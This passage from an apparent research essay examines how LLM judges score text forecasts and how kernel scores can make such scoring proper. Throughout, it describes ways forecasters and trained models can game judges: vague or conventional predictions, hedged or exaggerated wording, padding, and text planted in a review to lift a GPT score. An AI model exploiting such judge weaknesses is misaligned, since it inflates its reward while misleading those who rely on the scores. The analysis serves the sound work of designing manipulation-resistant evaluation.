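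To check LACER, annotators from the research team ranked ten candidate abstracts for each of ten real papers by similarity to the real abstract. Some candidates were written by models and others came from earlier papers. The team compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. LACER agreed with the annotators (0.57) about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (0.53). ROUGE-L, which counts shared word sequences, reached 0.27, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, reached 0.40.

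The team had first built a different measure, FacetScore. It splits each abstract into its purpose, mechanism, evaluation and type of contribution, has a language model rate the similarity of each part on a five-point scale, and averages the ratings. They dropped it because LACER agreed with the human rankings much better, which is a good reason when choosing a general measure of similarity. But separate ratings might have caught vagueness better, since an abstract that names no mechanism would have nothing to match on that part.

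Ajith and colleagues did not test deliberately generic abstracts, either as a baseline or in the human comparison. The closest thing is a baseline that submits one of the influential earlier papers, chosen at random, as if it were the forecast. It contains no prediction, and a paper of this kind serves as the example of a score of 1, yet it scores 4.31 on average. GPT-4o's forecasts score 4.71 and GPT-5's 5.64. Two open models that the team trained specifically for the task score about 4.0, which is lower than they would have scored by copying one of their inputs at random. A random paper from the same broad subject category scores only 1.27. LACER therefore gives little credit for matching the broad field but a lot for closely related work, which a forecaster can submit without predicting anything.

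A correct specific guess still scores far higher than a vague one. One paper in the benchmark found a direction in a language model's internal activations that shows whether a question can be answered from the text provided. GPT-4o proposed "a unified framework" for handling unanswerable questions and scored 4. An agent running on GPT-5, which could search the earlier literature, proposed detecting and steering answerability along directions in the model's hidden states, and scored 9. A forecaster with a good chance of scoring 9 has little reason to make a vague guess that scores 4. But even this agent averaged only 5.86, so guesses that good are not typical.

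Forecasters can also raise their scores by being conventional instead of vague. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) scores proposals by how close they are in meaning to papers later published at three leading machine-learning conferences. The paper lists as a limitation that this score "rewards mainstream or incremental research directions", because such papers dominate the conferences. A specific proposal in a crowded area can still be close in meaning to many published papers, much as "hold" was close to both a raise and a cut.

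### Firm claims and hedged ones

A similarity judge may also overlook the strength of a claim. Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MindCopilot*, studied a writing assistant that suggests how to continue a sentence, and compared ways of deciding whether a suggestion is close enough to what the writer wrote. In one of their examples, the writer's sentence was "Some studies suggest that vibe coding reduces cognitive load", and the suggestion was "Vibe coding reduces cognitive load." (Vibe coding means programming by describing what one wants to an AI model.) They use this pair to show how judging by similarity of meaning can accept a suggestion that states a tentative claim as fact. Their own criterion was meant to account for the strength of a claim.

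This is one case from a study of writing, and Fang and colleagues do not measure how often such errors occur. If judges of forecasts make the same error, "the bank will probably raise rates" and "the bank will raise rates" would score about the same when rates go up. The forecaster could then drop "probably" without penalty, leaving the buyer with no sign of her doubt. The same judge can therefore leave both vagueness about what will happen and false certainty about it unpenalized.

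In another of their examples, the author had written that the reaction yield "was measured at 300 K under 1 atm using gas chromatography", and the vaguer suggestion was that performance "was evaluated using standard experimental procedures". The suggestion passed all the basic checks for grammar and coherence. Only a later check, which compares the level of detail in the two texts, was designed to reject it.

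### Training on a similarity score

The most direct evidence would come from rating how specific a forecaster's predictions are before and after it is trained on graded similarity. Two projects come close to providing this evidence.

In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a small model summaries of two papers and asked it for the central insight of a later paper that built on both. During training, a judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight, and that rating was the reward. A different judge scored the model on papers published after the training period. The model's average score rose from 4.75 before training to 5.97 after, well above the scores of much larger commercial models.

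The judge is instructed to mark an answer down if it "generalizes/abstracts the insight" or leaves out the central mechanism. This might have kept the model's answers specific, but the study did not test that. Two doctoral students compared 15 pairs of answers from before and after training, and found that conceptual clarity improved while algorithmic complexity stayed about the same. A vague answer can still be clear, so neither rating is much evidence about specificity.

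He-Yueya and colleagues print two pairs of answers. They describe the trained model's answer in the second pair as narrower in scope and better grounded than the original model's, which made a bold claim that the source papers did not support. The trained model's answer is also far more tentative, using "could" or "might" six times, while the original uses neither word. That might be appropriate caution or the beginning of hedging, and one example is not enough to tell which.

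The other case is the forecaster that Li and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-7B. In the configuration they describe, a judge scores each idea against the five nearest future papers, and the reward is the highest of the five scores plus a small bonus for closeness in wording and meaning. Taking the highest score favours an idea that could fit any of several papers. In the blind ratings, this model's forecasts were the broadest, at 7.98 out of 12.

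A conversion program may have made the forecasts vague, which would be a simpler explanation than the reward. Before anyone rated the forecasts, the program cut the rationale to 500 characters and replaced the approach with a label that was typically four words long, which may have removed much of the detail. Nobody rated the same system's forecasts before training, and the researchers could not confirm that the tested version used the settings they describe. Being broad did not help the trained system much, since its Hit@5 was 0.545, below every strategy that used the untrained Qwen2.5-7B.

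So neither project measures specificity both before and after training. An experiment could do this fairly easily by applying Li and colleagues' blind rating to forecasts from a model saved at several points during training.

### Rules that might discourage vagueness

IdeaForecastBench has three rules that should make vagueness less rewarding. One rule allows each paper to count for only one idea, so a forecaster can't submit the same idea five times and get credit five times for one paper. This rule doesn't affect Hit@5, which requires only one credited idea. It also does little against a broad idea that fits several papers. Among the ten papers retrieved for each Summary forecast, an average of 1.47 passed for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 for GPT-4.1, so Qwen2.5-7B's broader forecasts more often had a second paper available when the first was already credited to another idea.

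The limit of five guesses stops a forecaster from listing hundreds of narrow ideas and waiting for one to come true. However, it also favors broad ideas, because each of the few guesses is more likely to succeed if it is broad. If five guesses succeed independently and each has a 20.5% chance, like the narrowest group of forecasts, at least one succeeds 68% of the time. With a 40.6% chance each, like the broadest group, at least one succeeds 93% of the time. Precision@5 reduces this advantage because it counts every success, not just the first, but it still scores a broad match as highly as a narrow one.

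Specificity criteria address the problem most directly, and explicit checks can bring a judge's decisions closer to those of humans. Fang and colleagues compared a judge that assessed only similarity of meaning with one that used a checklist covering level of detail, key entities and intent, among other things. On about 1,200 suggestions that experts had accepted or rejected, the checklist raised agreement with the experts from 66% to 82% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and from 75% to 81% with GPT-5.1, but made almost no difference with DeepSeek-V3.

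A judge that rates specificity while comparing a forecast with a paper that fits can mistake a vague forecast for a fulfilled one. Rating specificity before the outcome is known, as in the blind rating, avoids this. Li and colleagues used their blind rating only for analysis, and a buyer who wanted to base payments on it would have to decide how much more to pay for a specific match. In the study's data, the broadest group matched about twice as often as the narrowest, so the buyer would have to pay about twice as much for a narrow match for the two groups to earn the same on average. That ratio would be wrong for many individual forecasts, and a forecaster who knew the formula could choose whichever level of detail was overpaid.

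## What else raises a judge's score without adding information?

A vague forecast leaves information out, but a forecaster can also keep all her information and change only the wording. If the judge scores the new wording higher, she earns more without giving the buyer any more information. In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues tested text metrics for this weakness. Every metric in their study scores a text by comparing it with a reference text on the same task, much as a judge of forecasts compares a report with an outcome text.

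### Three tests for a metric

Researchers usually validate a metric by checking that it agrees with people. Xu and colleagues rank texts by the metric's scores and by human ratings of quality, then correlate the two rankings. They also run two tests that bear on incentives. In the degradation test, they remove information from a text, for instance by deleting every other sentence, and the metric passes if its average score falls significantly. In the manipulation test, they rewrite a text without adding anything relevant to the task, and the metric passes if its average score does not rise significantly.

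The tests used seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, none of which is a current leading model.

On each of the four datasets with human ratings, one of the judges had the highest correlation with those ratings of any metric. That correlation ranged from 0.32 for answers to medical questions to 0.63 for one set of peer reviews. BERTScore correlated negatively with the human ratings on both sets of peer reviews.

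The judges' scores also usually fell when information was missing. Three judges each failed only four or five of the 37 degradation tests. GPT-4o-mini failed ten, and on two datasets its scores did not fall significantly even when the researchers replaced a review with a review of something else.

The judges did much worse on the manipulation tests. Depending on the judge, rewrites raised scores in 18 to 26 of the 30 tests. The table pools the results for the four judges. Its totals differ because some rewrites made sense only for some kinds of text.

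| Rewrite | What it does to the text | Tests in which the judge's score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | Makes each claim noncommittal: "the method is effective" becomes "the method may have some merit" | 20 of 20 |
| Exaggerated | Pushes each claim to its strongest form: "a reasonable approach" becomes "a groundbreaking contribution" | 19 of 20 |
| Rephrased | Changes the style and keeps the meaning | 22 of 28 |
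| More favourable | Shifts the opinion towards praise | 8 of 12 |
| Less favourable | Shifts the opinion towards criticism | 7 of 12 |
| Padded | Appends the same empty filler sentences to every text | 7 of 28 |

Hedging and exaggeration both raised the judges' scores almost every time, even though they move a claim in opposite directions and so can't both bring it closer to what the writer thinks. GPT-4o-mini also gave higher scores on all three sets of peer reviews whether the rewrite made the opinion kinder or harsher.

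Xu and colleagues measure each effect in standard deviations, dividing the change in the average score by the typical spread of scores. The next table gives the effects for students' reviews of homework and for long answers to questions.

| Judge | Hedged, student reviews | Exaggerated, student reviews | Hedged, long answers | Exaggerated, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.16 | +0.14 | +0.48 | +0.40 |
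| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.12 | +0.11 | +0.39 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.74 | +0.52 | +0.79 | +0.62 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.30 lifts an average text to about the 62nd percentile, and a gain of 0.79 lifts it to about the 79th. The effects on student reviews are small for three of the judges. On the long answers, hedging raised scores more than exaggeration did with every judge.

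Some of the gain from hedging probably comes from smoother prose, because a language model did the rewriting. On the student reviews, rephrasing alone raised scores by 0.09 to 0.52, which accounts for most of the apparent effect of hedging there. Rephrasing does not explain all of the gains on question answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored hedged answers higher on both question-answering datasets, and GPT-5-mini did so on the medical one, but neither judge's scores rose significantly on those datasets when the answers were only rephrased.

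The weakness seems to come more from asking for a rating than from the model that gives it. When Xu and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compute a mutual-information score instead, it resisted all 30 rewrites.

These texts are reviews, summaries and answers, not forecasts. An honest forecaster who is unsure should write "may", but the tests suggest that a judge could score a forecast higher for saying "may" whether or not the forecaster is unsure, and higher for saying "certainly" too. The rewrites were also fixed in advance. Nobody searched for the wording that would most raise a particular judge's score, so a forecaster who did could gain more than these figures indicate. Wu and Hartline gave an early sign of this in 2024, when they found that text planted in a student's review could raise the score a GPT model gave it.

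### Plausible text from thin context

One of the degradation tests resembles what a lazy forecaster might do. Xu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a new text from a small part of the material: a paper's abstract, the opening of a news article, or a question alone. The results were fluent and on topic, but the model had been given little of the evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored these texts higher than the originals, by 0.28 standard deviations for news summaries, 0.69 for long answers and 1.18 for medical answers. GPT-5-mini also scored them higher, by 0.51 for long answers and 1.01 for medical answers, but its 0.12 increase for summaries was within the margin of error.

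The largest of these numbers is the easiest to explain without a mistake by the judge, because the new medical answers may have been better than the originals. A capable model can often answer a medical question from what it learned in training, and the original answers in that dataset were also machine-generated. The summaries are stronger evidence because the writer had not seen most of the article, although news articles tend to put the main facts first. Judges do not always reward texts with little information. For example, on a dataset of summaries of opinions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked such texts down by 2.51 standard deviations.

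The reviews of research papers are the closest parallel to forecasting. Three of the judges scored reviews written from the abstract alone between 0.03 and 0.18 standard deviations above the originals. A forecaster rewarded by such a judge could read the question, write a plausible story about what might happen, and score about as well as one who had spent a week on the evidence. She could do this while honestly reporting the vague belief she started with. Proper scoring rules give forecasters a reason to find out more, because a better-informed honest report has a higher expected score. A judge that rewards plausibility too much weakens that reason.

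### What moves a similarity score

Xu and colleagues' judges rated how good a text was. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) show in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* that a judge can also have quirks when it rates only similarity. They took passages of one to nineteen sentences from Wikipedia, altered one sentence in each, and asked seven models to rate from 0 to 100 how similar the altered passage was to the original. The alteration inserted a "not", swapped "and" with "or", or replaced a name, place or date with another from the same article. They also varied where the altered sentence appeared, how much text surrounded it, and whether that text came from the same article or an unrelated one. They tested each combination on at least 100 documents.

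All seven models penalised negation the most, which is encouraging, since a wrong forecast often amounts to the negation of the right one. But the size of the penalty varied. When the passage was a single sentence, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4 gave it an average similarity score of 18 with its negation, while GPT 5.6 Sol gave it 52. In the central bank example, the similarity score between a raise and a cut is 0.2. A judge like GPT 5.6 Sol might give a flatly wrong forecast about half the reward it gives a right one.

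Length reduces the penalty further. When one sentence was negated in passages of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT 5.6 Sol gave a score of 90 or more to 99% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so for 16%. A high score is reasonable as a measure of how similar two whole passages are, but the negated sentence might be the only one the buyer cares about. Our forecaster could surround "the bank will raise rates" with background that the announcement is likely to repeat, such as the current rate and the bank's inflation target, and get partial credit whatever the bank decided. She would gain less than the experiment suggests, because the rest of each Wikipedia passage matched word for word, and her background would not match the outcome text that closely.

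The order of sentences affects some judges' scores. GPT-4o took off up to 5.3 more points on average, and Gemma 4 up to 6.0, when the altered sentence was in the first half of a passage rather than the second. With either as judge, a forecaster might score slightly higher by putting her riskiest claim last. For the other five models, the effect was about one point or less when the surrounding text came from the same article.

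A forecaster has less control over how surrounding text affects the score. Scores were higher when the surrounding text was unrelated for 19 of the 21 combinations of model and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that related sentences can contradict the altered one, which makes the change look worse. The same mistake could therefore lower a forecaster's score by different amounts on different questions, depending on what else the outcome text contains.

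The buyer's instructions can affect the score more than the position of the altered sentence or its surroundings. With the main prompt, which describes what each range of scores means, Gemma 4 gave passages with a negated sentence an average of 81. Without those descriptions the average rose to 91, and with a rubric adapted from a standard similarity benchmark it fell to 64. Identical passages scored 100 more than 99% of the time under all three prompts, so the prompts differed specifically in how much a contradiction lowered the score.

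Aksoy and colleagues also tried replacing the model's overall rating with a formula. Gemma 4 listed the facts in each passage, and a program calculated the overlap between the two lists. The model listed the facts differently each time, so identical passages averaged only 58. An altered passage outscored an identical one of the same length 37 to 41% of the time.

Scores also vary by chance. When the researchers submitted the same single-sentence pairs twice, the two scores differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the model. This makes pay less predictable, but it doesn't by itself reward dishonesty if the forecaster cares about her average pay, because random errors average out. Errors that reliably favour one kind of text would raise her average pay if she wrote that kind of text.

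### Good on average, poor at choosing

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) explains why a judge whose scores correlate well with human ratings can falsely reassure a buyer. The study uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the answer it scored highest for each prompt counted as its choice, with ties broken at random. Landesberg compared these choices with reference labels for the quality of each answer.

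Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47, similar to the judges in Xu and colleagues' study. But it chose the best of four answers only 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Its choices captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones.

Most of the agreement between GPT-5's scores and the labels came from differences between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and these differences made up 81% of the variation in the labels and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores. Once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation dropped to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so about two-thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties.

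A forecaster chooses among possible reports on one question, so her incentives depend on how the judge ranks those reports, not on whether the judge can identify easy questions. An overall correlation can be high even when the judge ranks reports on the same question poorly.

Including bad answers in the test set can also inflate a judge's score. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, even though it was no better at telling the other four answers apart. A buyer who tests a judge on a mix of good forecasts and nonsense would get a similarly inflated result.

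On a sample of 500 prompts, five other judge models captured between 18.6% and 69.4% of the possible improvement. GPT-5.2 did best, so the problem may shrink as judges improve. Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, raised its share of the possible improvement from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs, mainly by almost eliminating ties. However, direct comparison did worse than separate scores in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed computing budget.

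Landesberg's judges rated the quality of chatbot answers without an outcome text to compare them with, which probably made their job harder than judging a forecast. But the four answers in the main test came from different models or set-ups, so they may have been easier to tell apart than several forecasts from a single model. In a pilot with four answers from one model, the judge's overall correlation was 0.70, but its choices captured only 2.2% of the possible improvement. That figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

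### Why a judge's errors break a proper score

Suppose a buyer has found a proper scoring rule for text, S(r, y), and uses a language model to compute it. The model's average score for report r and outcome y is J(r, y), which differs from the intended score by an error e(r, y). Write E for an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's belief. Her expected pay is

E[J(r, y)] = E[S(r, y)] + E[e(r, y)].

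The honest report maximises the first term, because S is proper, but it need not maximise the second. The forecaster maximises the sum, so she will give up some of the intended score whenever she can gain more from the judge's error.

A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.79 if she says 70% and 0.78 if she says 80%. If the judge is biased toward confident writing and adds 0.03 to the score of any forecast of 80% or more, her expected score for saying 80% rises to 0.81. She then does better by overstating her belief, so the rule the buyer actually applies is no longer proper.

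The damage is limited if the errors are small. Let ε be the largest error the judge makes in either direction, for any report and any outcome, and let h be the honest report. For any other report r,

E[J(r, y)] ≤ E[S(r, y)] + ε ≤ E[S(h, y)] + ε ≤ E[J(h, y)] + 2ε.

The first step holds because the judge scores r at most ε too high, the second because S is proper, and the third because the judge scores h at most ε too low. A forecaster can therefore gain at most 2ε by being dishonest. Xu and colleagues use the same three steps to bound how much a rewrite can gain under a mutual-information score.

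The bound limits how much the forecaster can gain by misreporting, but even a small gain can make a large misreport worthwhile. Under the Brier score, reporting r when you believe p lowers your expected reward by (r − p)², so errors of up to ε could make any report with (r − p)² below 2ε worthwhile. If ε is 0.01, the forecaster who believes 70% might do best with any report between about 56% and 84%. If ε is 0.05, the range runs from about 38% to 100%. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper is more fragile, because some dishonest reports already have the same expected score as the honest one, and any error in their favour makes them score higher.

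The bound also assumes that the intended score is proper. Similarity scores are not proper and already reward hedging, so the judge's errors add to that reward.

The judge's error must be small for every possible report, which is hard to achieve. Suppose a judge is within 0.01 of the right score for 999 of a thousand possible reports and scores the remaining one 0.30 too high. Its average error is about 0.01, and a buyer who checks fifty reports at random has a 95% chance of missing the bad one. But the forecaster has a strong incentive to submit that report, so the size of the judge's other errors hardly matters.

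Forecasts in words make this worse, because a buyer can check only a tiny fraction of the practically unlimited possible texts. The buyer usually checks ordinary texts and so may miss the ones that exploit a judge, which are likely to be unusual. Xu and colleagues call small error across all manipulated texts "a strong condition" for this reason.

Gemma 4's scores give a rough sense of how large ε can be. Its average score for the same passages was 64, 81 or 91, depending on which of three prompts it was given. Whatever the right average is, at least one prompt misses it by 13.5 points or more. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is an ε of at least 0.135 and a possible gain of up to 0.27. If errors of that size carried over to a Brier score, the bound could not rule out that a forecaster could gain by misstating a probability by 50 percentage points.

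The buyer can tolerate errors in the judge's scores, though, as long as they are the same for every report a forecaster might submit on a question, because a uniform error doesn't change the forecaster's best report. Xu and colleagues propose testing judges with an adversary that searches for rewrites that raise the score without adding information. Each rewrite it finds shows that the errors differ by at least enough to allow that gain, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no such rewrite exists.

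## Can a similarity measure be turned into a proper scoring rule?

A buyer can repair similarity pay by adding a second term. In the rain example, the forecaster believed rain had a 70% chance, but she did best by saying 100% because her pay was 1 minus the absolute error. Suppose the buyer adds a bonus of r(1 − r), where r is the probability she states. The bonus rewards her for admitting doubt, since it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Saying 70% now earns a bonus of 0.21, which raises her expected pay from 0.58 to 0.79, while saying 100% earns no bonus and leaves her at 0.70. These totals are her expected Brier scores, because 1 − |r − y| + r(1 − r) equals 1 − (r − y)² when y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

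A *kernel score* makes the same kind of correction for any outcomes that a buyer can compare in pairs. (A kernel is a function that takes two objects and returns a number for how alike they are.) The report is now a distribution P over texts, that is, several possible texts with a probability for each. The forecaster earns

S(P, y) = 2 × [average similarity between y and a text drawn from P] − [average similarity between two texts drawn independently from P].

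The amount subtracted is the report's *self-similarity*. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) writes the score as a penalty based on distances. It explains that rewarding only closeness to the outcome would favour a forecast concentrated on a single point, and that the other term rewards the forecaster for admitting uncertainty.

The next table applies the formula to the central bank example, with the judge's original scores.

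| Report | Average similarity to the outcome | Self-similarity | Expected kernel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% raise, 35% cut, 25% hold (honest) | 0.551 | 0.551 | **0.551** |
| One third each | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.544 |
| 60% raise, 25% cut, 15% hold | 0.557 | 0.607 | 0.507 |
| The vague text, with certainty | **0.600** | 1 | 0.200 |
| "Raise", with certainty | 0.570 | 1 | 0.140 |

The first column of numbers shows the rewards under plain similarity, where the honest report ranks second to last. With the correction, it ranks first. A single text submitted with certainty has a self-similarity of 1, so the vague text now scores far below the honest report. The incentive against small misstatements is weak, though. Spreading the probability evenly lowers the forecaster's reward by only 0.007, compared with 0.012 under the Brier score.

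### The condition on the similarity table

Write K for the table of similarity scores between texts, and PᵀKp for the average similarity between a text drawn from P and one drawn from the belief p. The forecaster's expected score is 2PᵀKp − PᵀKP. If K is symmetric, so that s(a, b) = s(b, a), this rearranges to

pᵀKp − (P − p)ᵀK(P − p).

The left part depends only on her belief, so no report can change it. The right part is what she expects to lose by misreporting. To calculate it, we subtract the believed probability of each text from the reported one, multiply the differences for every possible pairing of texts (including each text with itself), weight each product by the similarity of the two texts, and add up the results. For the report of 60, 25 and 15%, the differences are +0.20, −0.10 and −0.10, and the sum is 0.044, which is the gap between that report and the honest one in the table.

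Honesty is optimal as long as this sum is never negative. The differences between two distributions always add up to zero, so K must be *positive definite on differences*, meaning that the sum is at least zero for every list of differences that adds up to zero. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) states that, for a finite set of outcomes, the kernel score is proper if and only if K meets this condition, and strictly proper if and only if the sum is above zero for every such list except the one that is all zeros.

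Waghmare and Ziegel give an equivalent geometric condition. It must be possible to place the texts as points in some space, perhaps with very many dimensions, so that the squared distance between texts a and b is s(a, a) + s(b, b) − 2s(a, b). Each distribution then has an average position, and the expected loss from misreporting is the squared distance between the average positions of the report and the belief. Strict propriety requires different beliefs to have different average positions.

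The similarity scores don't have to be correct to meet the condition. A kernel score stays proper under any bias in the judge that leaves the table symmetric and positive definite on differences. For example, the judge could give the vague text 0.5 or 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the honest report would still earn the most. Random variation between repeated ratings also averages out, because the score only adds and subtracts ratings.

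### Familiar scores of this kind

If the judge only decides whether two outcomes match, and no two different outcomes do, K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The kernel score is then 2P(y) minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which equals 1 minus Brier's sum of squared errors. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) credits Eaton (1981) with the first kernel version of the Brier score.

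For numbers, the natural measure of similarity is minus the distance |x − y|. Up to a constant factor and the choice of sign, the resulting score is the *continuous ranked probability score*, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the most popular score in meteorology for real-valued variables. It equals the Brier penalty for the event "the outcome is at most x", added up over every threshold x. The *energy score* extends this to lists of numbers, such as the temperatures in several cities, by using the straight-line distance between two lists, raised to a power between 0 and 2. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) notes that the log score does not belong to the family.

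Hilfiker and colleagues build kernel scores for outcomes that form a network. If the outcomes lie in order along a line, as cut, hold and raise do, counting the steps between them gives the *ranked probability score*, which penalises probability more the further it lies from the true category. Outcomes can also form a taxonomy, such as a tree of image categories in which a golden retriever is nearer to a Labrador than to an elephant. A common measure for taxonomies counts the steps between the forecast's most likely category and the true one. It is improper for the same reason as plain similarity pay, and they offer a strictly proper kernel score in its place. A buyer of written forecasts could use such a tree instead of a judge's ratings, but someone would have to build it beforehand and decide where each text belongs.

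### Scoring from samples

Nobody can list every sentence a forecaster might have written and attach a probability to each. With a language model, the buyer can instead run the same prompt several times and treat the answers as samples from P. For m samples x₁ to xₘ, Waghmare and Ziegel give an estimate that in our notation is

(2/m) × Σ s(xᵢ, y) − (1/(m(m − 1))) × Σ s(xᵢ, xⱼ), where the second sum leaves out each sample's similarity to itself.

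The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average over all samples the model might produce is the exact kernel score. With two samples, it reduces to s(x₁, y) + s(x₂, y) − s(x₁, x₂). If the samples are "raise" and "hold", the score is 1 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 1 when the bank raises rates and 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 when it cuts them. Two "raise" samples also score 1 when the bank raises rates, but −0.6 when it cuts them.

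Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner (2022), in *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models*, work out which scores a buyer can compute in this way. The chance of drawing a particular set of m samples is a product of m probabilities, so the expected score must be a polynomial of degree at most m in the model's probabilities. With one sample the expected score is linear, so some forecast that puts all its probability on a single text scores at least as well as any other, and the score can't be strictly proper. Two samples and one outcome are enough for the Brier score, however many sentences are possible. No fixed number of samples is enough for the log score, because a logarithm isn't a polynomial, but a buyer can compute it by drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution.

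With exact matching, however, two sampled sentences will almost never match the outcome text or each other, so a sample-based Brier score would nearly always be zero. The score would still be proper, but almost useless to the buyer. Graded similarity gives a usable signal from the same few samples.

Shen, Guo and Bach (2026) demonstrate this outside language in *Generalized Engression Models*. They fitted a model to the presence or absence of 242 plant species on plots of arctic vegetation. There are 2^242 possible patterns, and the model had only 600 plots to learn from. They scored it with the energy score, computed from the model's own draws, and it predicted which species occur together as well as or better than models built for that purpose.

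Frongillo and colleagues prove that Brier's formula isn't proper when applied to the frequency of each answer among the samples. Random variation in the frequencies adds to the penalty, and the forecaster can reduce this added penalty by reporting more certainty than she has. In their example of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, the best report is always below 10%. By their formula, it is about 5.6% with ten samples and zero with five or fewer. The unbiased estimate avoids this problem by not comparing a sample with itself.

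The samples must also be independent. A forecaster who can choose both texts should submit one "raise" and one "cut". These are so dissimilar that the estimate subtracts only 0.2, and her expected score is 0.57 + 0.53 − 0.2 = 0.90, far above the 0.551 for honest sampling. A buyer can prevent this by running a language model separately for each sample. But a person who submits a list of scenarios can pick contrasting ones, and so can a model that writes several ideas in one answer, as the models in Li and colleagues' benchmark did. For such a list, the buyer should ask for a probability for each text and use the exact formula, which includes each text's similarity to itself. "Raise" and "cut" at 50% each would then earn 0.50, less than the honest report.

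### How a vague text can still win

If the judge rates the vague text 0.8 against every decision, that text's expected kernel score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.60. The honest report's expected score is still 0.551, so the forecaster would do better to submit the vague text. The guarantee fails once the rating exceeds 0.775. Just above that rating, a forecaster who believes 37.5% raise, 37.5% cut and 25% hold expects a higher score from the vague text. At higher ratings, this is true for more beliefs.

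The geometric condition explains the limit. The judge's ratings place the three decisions at the corners of a triangle, with "raise" and "cut" 1.26 apart and "hold" 1.10 from each. A text equally distant from all three corners must be at least 0.67 from each, which is the radius of the circle through them. A rating of 0.775 puts the vague text at the centre of that circle. A rating of 0.8 would require it to be 0.63 from each corner, which is impossible.

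Using many vague texts lowers the limit. Suppose the judge gives 0.6 when it compares any vague sentence about the bank with either a decision or another vague sentence. A forecaster who draws her samples at random from nine or more such sentences has a self-similarity of less than 0.65, and her expected score exceeds 0.551. The score approaches 0.60 as the number of sentences grows. So the buyer needs a judge that rates vague texts as similar to one another and gives them low scores against real outcomes.

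Match verdicts can fail in the same way. A judge that accepts any text without errors will match the vague text to all three decisions, even though the decisions don't match one another. The vague text then earns 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, compared with 0.345 for an honest forecast. Match verdicts give a proper kernel score only if they sort texts into separate groups, so that two texts that match a third also match each other.

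### Similarity between embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose the similarity of two texts is the *inner product* of their embeddings, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each text is then a point in a space, and the expected loss from misreporting is a squared distance, which can't be negative. This holds even if the embeddings capture meaning badly. The same is true of cosine similarity, which is the inner product of embeddings scaled to length 1. If the buyer fixes the embedding model in advance, no text, however vague, can have a higher expected score than the honest report.

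Strict propriety is harder to get because the score doesn't distinguish between texts with the same embedding, or between beliefs with the same average embedding. If the embedding of "hold" lay exactly halfway between those of "raise" and "cut", a forecaster who was certain of a hold could report an even split between a raise and a cut and expect the same score. Such ties must exist whenever the number of possible texts exceeds the number of entries in an embedding by more than one.

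A Gaussian kernel on the same embeddings can remove the ties between texts whose embeddings differ. Under this kernel, similarity falls along a bell-shaped curve as the distance between two embeddings grows. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) explains that a score from a bounded, positive definite kernel is strictly proper when the kernel is *characteristic*, meaning that it gives every distribution its own average position. Gaussian kernels have this property. A buyer could also use the text similarity measure from *VOYAGER* (2025), a method for generating varied datasets. The measure gives 70% of the weight to a Gaussian-type kernel on embeddings and 30% to the share of words that two texts have in common. Both parts are positive definite, so the mixture is too.

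Even without exact ties, the forecaster has little reason to be accurate about differences between texts with very similar embeddings. If she moves probability δ from one text to another, her expected score falls by 2δ²(1 − s), where s is the similarity of the two texts. Moving 50 percentage points from "raise" to "cut" lowers it by 0.40. Two texts that differ only in the size of the rate rise might have a similarity of 0.98, and moving 50 points between them would lower it by only 0.01.

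The forecaster is scored on her belief about the outcome text, which covers the wording of the announcement as well as the decision. If the embedding reflects length or style, part of her pay depends on guessing how the buyer will word the text. The buyer can limit this by telling her what format the outcome texts will have.

### Ratings from a prompted judge

A language model asked to rate similarity does not compute an inner product of fixed embeddings, so its ratings may not be symmetric or positive definite.

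People's ratings aren't symmetric either. Tversky and Gati found that people rated two countries as more similar when the less prominent one came first. For example, they rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with eight language models, including GPT-4, the strongest, in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*. The models' ratings often changed with the order. But fewer than ten of the 96 combinations of model, setting and wording showed a significant effect in the same direction as in people that also disappeared when the model saw both orders in one prompt.

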